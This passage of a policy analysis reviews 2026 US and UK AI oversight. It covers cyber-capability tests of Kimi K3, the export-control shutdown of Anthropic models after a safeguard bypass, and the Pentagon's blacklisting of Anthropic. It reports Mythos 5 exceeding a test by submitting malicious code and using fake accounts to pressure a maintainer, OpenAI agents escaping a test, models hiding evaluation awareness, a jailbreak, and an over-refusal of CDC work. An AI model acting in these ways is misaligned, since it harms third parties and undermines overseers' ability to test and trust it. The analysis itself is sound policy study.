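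The administration can reply that a developer remains legally free to release its model without a test. A licensing system would stop a company from operating without a licence, but it would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal, which a company needs most when it thinks officials are wrong. An informal system with a secret threshold gives officials much of the power of licensing with fewer limits. The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a developer that declined to take part and faced no consequences.

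The scheme could also be too weak. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find dangers. Some developers might face strong pressure to participate, while others with less government business to lose might ignore the scheme.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model after its release and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. Neither government had an obvious way to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights, but they could warn defenders about the model's cyber capabilities beforehand.

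The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model receives each flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. The testers also ran The Last Ones, which gives the model initial access to a simulated network of about 20 machines.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
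| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that gave full control over the code a target runs | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones (32 steps) | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but clearly ahead of earlier open-weight ones. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks without further help if someone gave it initial access and directed it to attack.

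The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. It had no human defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and included a route through the network that its designers had deliberately left. The American models in the comparison also had their safeguards off, and customers can't normally get them that way. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Kimi K3 succeeded once, so a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%.

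Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The assessment had no visible effect on that decision. It was mainly useful to companies with old, unpatched systems, which learned that a model anyone could download could carry out this kind of intrusion. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that open models still trail closed ones on such tasks but are catching up. A government deciding how long to delay an American model needs to know how soon an open one will have the same abilities, and repeated tests of this kind can help it estimate that.

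### What limits the testers

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. The example developer would earn that much in less than two hours. In April the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now also CAISI's acting director. Reuters reported that a White House official saw poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a reason to move the testers' leadership closer to the White House. Closer ties might bring more money but wouldn't by themselves replace the experts who have left.

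Even a well-funded body can't discover all of a model's abilities in 30 days. Researchers took far longer than that to notice how much better GPT-3 reasoned when asked to work step by step. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much more informative than one that doesn't.

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found that no real-world harm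 resulted.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1 it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, a single mistake reduced the British government's ability to check new models, during a year of unusually rapid releases.

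Part of the danger comes before release. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how they run and contain them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during one of OpenAI's own tests. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask about a model while still building it, but the 30-day access period depends on a planned release to partners. A company could use a model internally for months, or never release it, without starting the access period.

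Testers also have to consider that a model may suspect it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from the institute's pre-release testing that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. In nearly every case, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently when it believes the consequences are real.

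A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be hard to detect. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, recognised tests more often than its predecessor but mentioned this much less often. Researchers still don't know how much difference this makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic reports how often such awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices but says little about how its behaviour changed.

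A model that completes a simulated attack has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. But a model that fails may have held back, and one that obeys the rules may have done so only because it suspected a test. Governments should therefore trust alarming results more than reassuring ones, and keep monitoring models after release.

### Does early access make the public safer?

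The case for early access is strongest when a model finds flaws that somebody can repair. Executive Order 14409 also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. If testers used a model like Mythos to find a flaw in hospital software and told the manufacturer at once, hospitals could have a month or more to install the repair before attackers got a similar tool. The model's developer could do this without the government, but officials can reach more of the organisations at risk and have no product to sell.

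The NSA might prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it to spy on another country. The flaw would then stay open to anyone else who found it. The order requires limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but whatever limits officials chose are in a framework that the public can't read.

How much extra power an agency gains depends on what it receives. Early access to an ordinary commercial model gives it at most a few weeks' advantage, since it could buy the same model after release. A version without safeguards is more valuable, because ordinary customers never get one. The danger would be smaller if a civilian body such as CAISI ran the tests and passed findings, rather than the model itself, to the intelligence agencies. But those agencies have hacking expertise that a small civilian office would struggle to match, so some of them would probably still need to help design the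 tests.

A developer could also present a government test as official approval. If the NSA decides that a model isn't a covered frontier model, that means only that its hacking ability was below a secret threshold. Customers might take the decision to mean that the model is safe, and a company's lawyers might cite it in court as proof of care. The Kimi K3 assessment shows how testers can reduce this risk. Its testers published what they had measured, admitted that their overall estimate of the model's ability rested on a single benchmark, and explained how the simulation differed from a real network. The American framework can't reduce the risk this way while its threshold and results remain secret.

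Countries without a leading developer depend on others for all of this information. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the United States can withdraw access to its companies' models within days, even from allies, and recommend negotiating guarantees in advance. The European Commission has an agreement to access Mythos, which could help European officials learn which systems to repair first. But a developer cannot guarantee access if the US government forbids the export, so European governments would also need a commitment from the United States.

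## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order for voluntary early testing, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its two newest models to foreign nationals without a licence. Anthropic switched both off worldwide that evening. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

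### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and passed certain requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was meant only for trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

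On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

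Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, the White House adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. These accounts are partly compatible, since hours of calls could have ended in a 90-minute ultimatum.

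The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

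Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

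### How export law reached a hosted model

Customers of a hosted model send requests over the internet and receive answers, while the model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Nothing is shipped across a border, as chips are, but American export law also covers intangible technology. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, so a control can apply to an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa.

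Commerce can impose such a control on a single company immediately, without a public rule, by sending an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often sent these letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Unlike those letters, which concerned specific buyers, this one covered every foreigner in the world.

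Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

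Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible but thought it depended on what the government was treating as the export. There are three candidates:

| The export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain them | A ban on all use makes sense only if the safeguards don't work |
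| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software |

Lutnick's letter apparently relied on the broadest reading. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce said that using software remotely was not an export unless the technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

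The order's worldwide scope raised another doubt, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries and the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Commerce could argue that a Chinese spy might pose as a customer in a friendly country, but the spy could also pose as an American. The argument therefore supports better identity checks or a full shutdown more than a ban based on nationality.

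Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure, asking in a letter whether Commerce had followed the steps the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

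Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allows. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a court to block. The withdrawal also left the legal questions open, so the government could try the same approach again.

### What the Amazon report showed

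In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says Amazon's researchers bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration code, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of Mythos's distinctive abilities.

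Anthropic had a stake in that result, but some outsiders supported it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and thought the prompts were designed for defensive work. The security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved, said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, but the letter is weaker evidence about the bypass because Luta Security acknowledged that colleagues who shared its view hadn't yet read the report.

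The government has said much less. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Neither statement addresses the finding that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI's opinion is hard to reconcile with the order, which came from the same department.

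The government has a good argument regardless of how serious these particular vulnerabilities were. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market posed less risk because they were less capable than Mythos. A gap in Fable's safeguards might be the first sign of a way to reach all of Mythos's hacking ability, whereas a gap in Haiku's exposes only what Haiku can do. Officials couldn't have known within a day how far the gap in Fable's safeguards extended.

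That argument justifies a short pause better than it justifies 18 days. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said that recalling models over any narrow bypass would essentially stop new releases across the industry. This second claim is probably right, since UK AISI's testers had got past the safeguards of every system they examined. But Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, so the government will need a way to decide when a bypass is serious enough to act on.

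Officials may have had another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says officials never mentioned this when discussing the order. If the suspicion was correct, the order was easier to justify, but a better filter on Fable 5 would have done little about the group's access to Mythos.

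Some critics suspected the order was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

### What the order gained and cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well it would stop other techniques.

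The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, particularly in routine coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare and how dangerous the real attacks are. If one request in 10,000 used the bypass and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 1% of harmless requests (both figures are invented), it would block about 100 harmless requests for every attack it stopped. That would be a small burden if it prevented a disaster, but a large one if the attacker could get the same help from Haiku.

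Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models.
- It will investigate serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, tell officials about them and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary testing and security standard for the whole industry.

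Testing the safeguards together with the model may be the most useful of these commitments, because the dispute was about whether a safeguard worked. But Anthropic says the commitments partly reflect nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so they can't all be attributed to the order. They are also promises with no stated penalty for breaking them, though the government could send another letter. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce.

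Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. Anthropic therefore has an interest in including that measure, though the measure is sensible. With an agreed scale, both sides would at least have had to say on June 12 how serious they thought the bypass was.

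Customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company's internal tools can call a model automatically, so some businesses may not have known they were exposed. Many customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which limited the damage.

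The order was also far more expensive for a developer than any state fine. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earned a tenth of it from the withdrawn model (an invented figure), 18 days offline would cost it up to $247 million. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public that month, so uncertainty about its best products could have cost it more than the lost sales.

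The order also hurt defenders. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 companies had access to Mythos through Glasswing early in June. Nobody outside Anthropic could use Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the June 26 approval covered only some American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for the others, including its international partners, when the controls ended.

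### Did catastrophic risk fall?

The order kept a powerful hacking tool from both attackers and defenders, so it could have raised or lowered the risk. If weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, blocking the technique took almost nothing away from attackers. But the pause may have prevented serious attacks if someone could have extended the technique to reach Mythos's full abilities.

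CAISI's evaluations could help show which is true. The House members asked Lutnick for the technical tests behind the order and asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard. They requested a reply by June 26. In August, senators still had "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect", as they wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office.

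Anthropic's records could show whether anyone had used the bypass to cause harm. The company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and the model had been public for only three days before the order, so an independent reviewer could have searched the data from the whole period. Estimating how much the shutdown hindered defenders would require Glasswing members to report how many serious flaws they found and repaired before, during and after it.

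Even a complete answer about hacking would leave out other dangers. The order didn't stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models internally or training their successors. The new classifier was meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5 and would not have prevented Mythos 5's misconduct during UK AISI's July test.

The order's larger effect may be on what companies tell the government in future. Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for testing before its release, but this didn't prevent the order. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with officials. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who argued that Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. A developer that believes this might also warn the public less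 about its next model, which would make everyone less safe.

Kessler expects the opposite. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Fear of a recall may well persuade companies to submit their models for testing. It is less likely to make them voluntarily report problems with a model already on sale, because doing so could trigger a recall.

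### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Two White House offices had requested this because they wanted to test the model's security before a wider release. Quartz (2026) reported that the group had about 20 partners and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

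OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary and temporary. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Tom's Hardware cites sources who say Lutnick had called Altman to warn against a public release without approval, which, if true, gave OpenAI reason to doubt that it could refuse to cooperate.

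The Anthropic order can explain only part of OpenAI's compliance. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. The order probably made it harder for OpenAI to refuse a request it was already inclined to accept.

The limit on GPT-5.6 also put pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. OpenAI could still sell its older models, but it could not use the last days of Fable's absence to win over the public with a new one. The two companies were nevertheless treated differently, because OpenAI could plan its launch around the restriction while Anthropic had to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

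### Allies and customers

The shutdown alarmed allied governments, whose hospitals and companies had lost a service because of a decision in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, businesses and researchers had been using Fable 5. The State of AI reports that Canadian prime minister Mark Carney cited the shutdown before a G7 summit as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology.

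In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), law professor Théodore Christakis disagreed that Washington had used a "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis argued that the order may have reflected a real security concern or a disproportionate response to one, but wasn't a deliberate move against allies. The distinction matters for diplomacy, but a hospital that loses its AI system has to work without it whether or not the loss was intended.

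Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and afterwards could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. If allies respond to the June order by building frontier models, more developers will be competing, and the United States will be able to restrain a smaller share of them. Few countries could afford to keep up with the leaders, however, so many would probably choose an open-weight model instead. They could run it without fear of a foreign shutdown, but nobody could recall it if it proved dangerous.

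There is little evidence yet that customers have switched suppliers. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic" suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI. Neither supports its claim with usage or sales figures. A proper test would compare each supplier's share of customers before and after June 12, preferably by country. It would also have to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of Kimi K3, whose release five weeks later gave customers another reason to switch.

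## Contracts, blacklisting and threats to compel supply

When the Commerce Department issued its June order, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, one of its customers. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 the government threatened to blacklist the company and to force it to supply Claude without those limits. It then banned Anthropic from federal work.

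### What a government can do as a customer

Like any buyer, a government can write the terms it wants into a contract without needing a special law, and a supplier that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A developer that accepts this clause gives up any say over lawful uses.

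A government can also exclude a supplier. Ordinary debarment, which bars a company from federal contracts, normally comes with notice and a chance to respond, but a supply chain risk designation, which finds that a supplier endangers sensitive government systems, can take effect immediately. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41 both allow such designations. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first American company to receive one.

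Exclusion spreads through contractors, because many of them build other companies' software into what they sell to the military. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, the government told a court that the section 3252 designation still allowed contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use Anthropic's coding tool under a general licence to write software for a national security system. But Mayer Brown reports that by July contractors were receiving demands to find and remove Claude and certify that they didn't use it. The demands differed between agencies, and even between offices of the same agency. A contractor that can't tell which rule applies may drop Claude altogether, even for uses the designation allows.

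The last option is to use the Defense Production Act to make a company accept a defence contract and fill it ahead of other orders. It is unclear whether the president could also use the Act to rewrite a company's terms. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, regulations under the Act generally let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, or for an item the supplier doesn't sell. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms and that it sold no version of Claude without them.

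Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, also argues that compelling Anthropic would have been unconstitutional. Anthropic would have had to create new models that would carry out surveillance and run autonomous weapons, Özden argues, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *303 Creative v. Elenis* protects people from having to create expressive work they object to. The argument would be stronger if Claude itself had been refusing the tasks. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, so the Pentagon may have needed only a different contract rather than new models.

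### From partnership to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

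Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company agreed to drop all but two. Dario Amodei defended those two in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to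 another supplier.

The Pentagon had its own concerns. Michael later told the court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

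Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

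Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

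Michael then wrote a four-page risk assessment on March 2, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used both laws and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under section 4713. On March 26, Lin blocked the measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the section 4713 designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, the trade publication MeriTalk reports.

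The two laws define the danger differently, and the law firm Jones Walker notes that section 4713 also covers far more of the government.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 law on sensitive Pentagon technology | 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "manipulate" a product |
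| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | The whole federal procurement system |
| Ruling | Illegal (August 27) | Legal, by 2 to 1 (September 25) |

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that openly taking a position on contract terms is not similar. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, so its only remaining ground was that it did not trust the company.

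Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped legally required steps. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered milder measures. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She rejected a separate claim about the limits of presidential power. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

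A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, because the section 4713 designation remained in force.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that designation. Bot Mutiny quotes their reasoning at length. The judges held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They considered it irrelevant that Anthropic had no remote switch, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. They accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break"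 instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They also found that the lack of advance notice had not harmed Anthropic, since the company later had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

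Henderson's reading fits the rest of the definition better, because a list of hostile acts is an odd place for a rule about contract terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. But the majority has a reasonable reply. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and courts usually assume such changes are deliberate.

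The different definitions explain only part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but the two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term, which the Constitution does not protect in the same way. Lin was also reviewing broader orders by Trump and Hegseth that used openly hostile language. But both designations rested largely on the same memo by Michael, so at least one court has probably misjudged his reasons.

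On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case. Morse's evidence is a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

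### The government's case

Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do. If a supplier can forbid something the law allows, its unelected executives make part of that decision. Anthropic may be right that surveillance law is out of date, but in a democracy the usual remedy is for Congress to change the law. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

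That uncertainty could lead to deaths. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" have no precise boundaries, and a commander may have only minutes to decide whether a planned use counts as either. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the commander would then have to call Anthropic. Anthropic might also add limits later. At the hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

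Nobody can inspect a model's weights, as a buyer would inspect aircraft parts, and find every circumstance in which it will refuse an order. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. A milder version of this had already happened in 2025, when a safeguard in the ordinary commercial version of Claude unintentionally obstructed legitimate government work by refusing some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic had acted in bad faith, and it worked with the agency to fix the problem.

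Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but even careful testers can miss a rare refusal. The government conceded that this difficulty applies to every developer's models. It justifies testing all of them more rigorously and keeping more than one supplier, but not singling out Anthropic.

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must get intellectual property rights from any contractor before it can modify and upgrade that contractor's military AI systems, with or without the contractor's help. The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring those rights in August 2025 and was in dispute with Anthropic within five months. A government that negotiates for such rights early, while several suppliers are competing, has less need to threaten one of them later.

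### The case that the ban punished a safeguard

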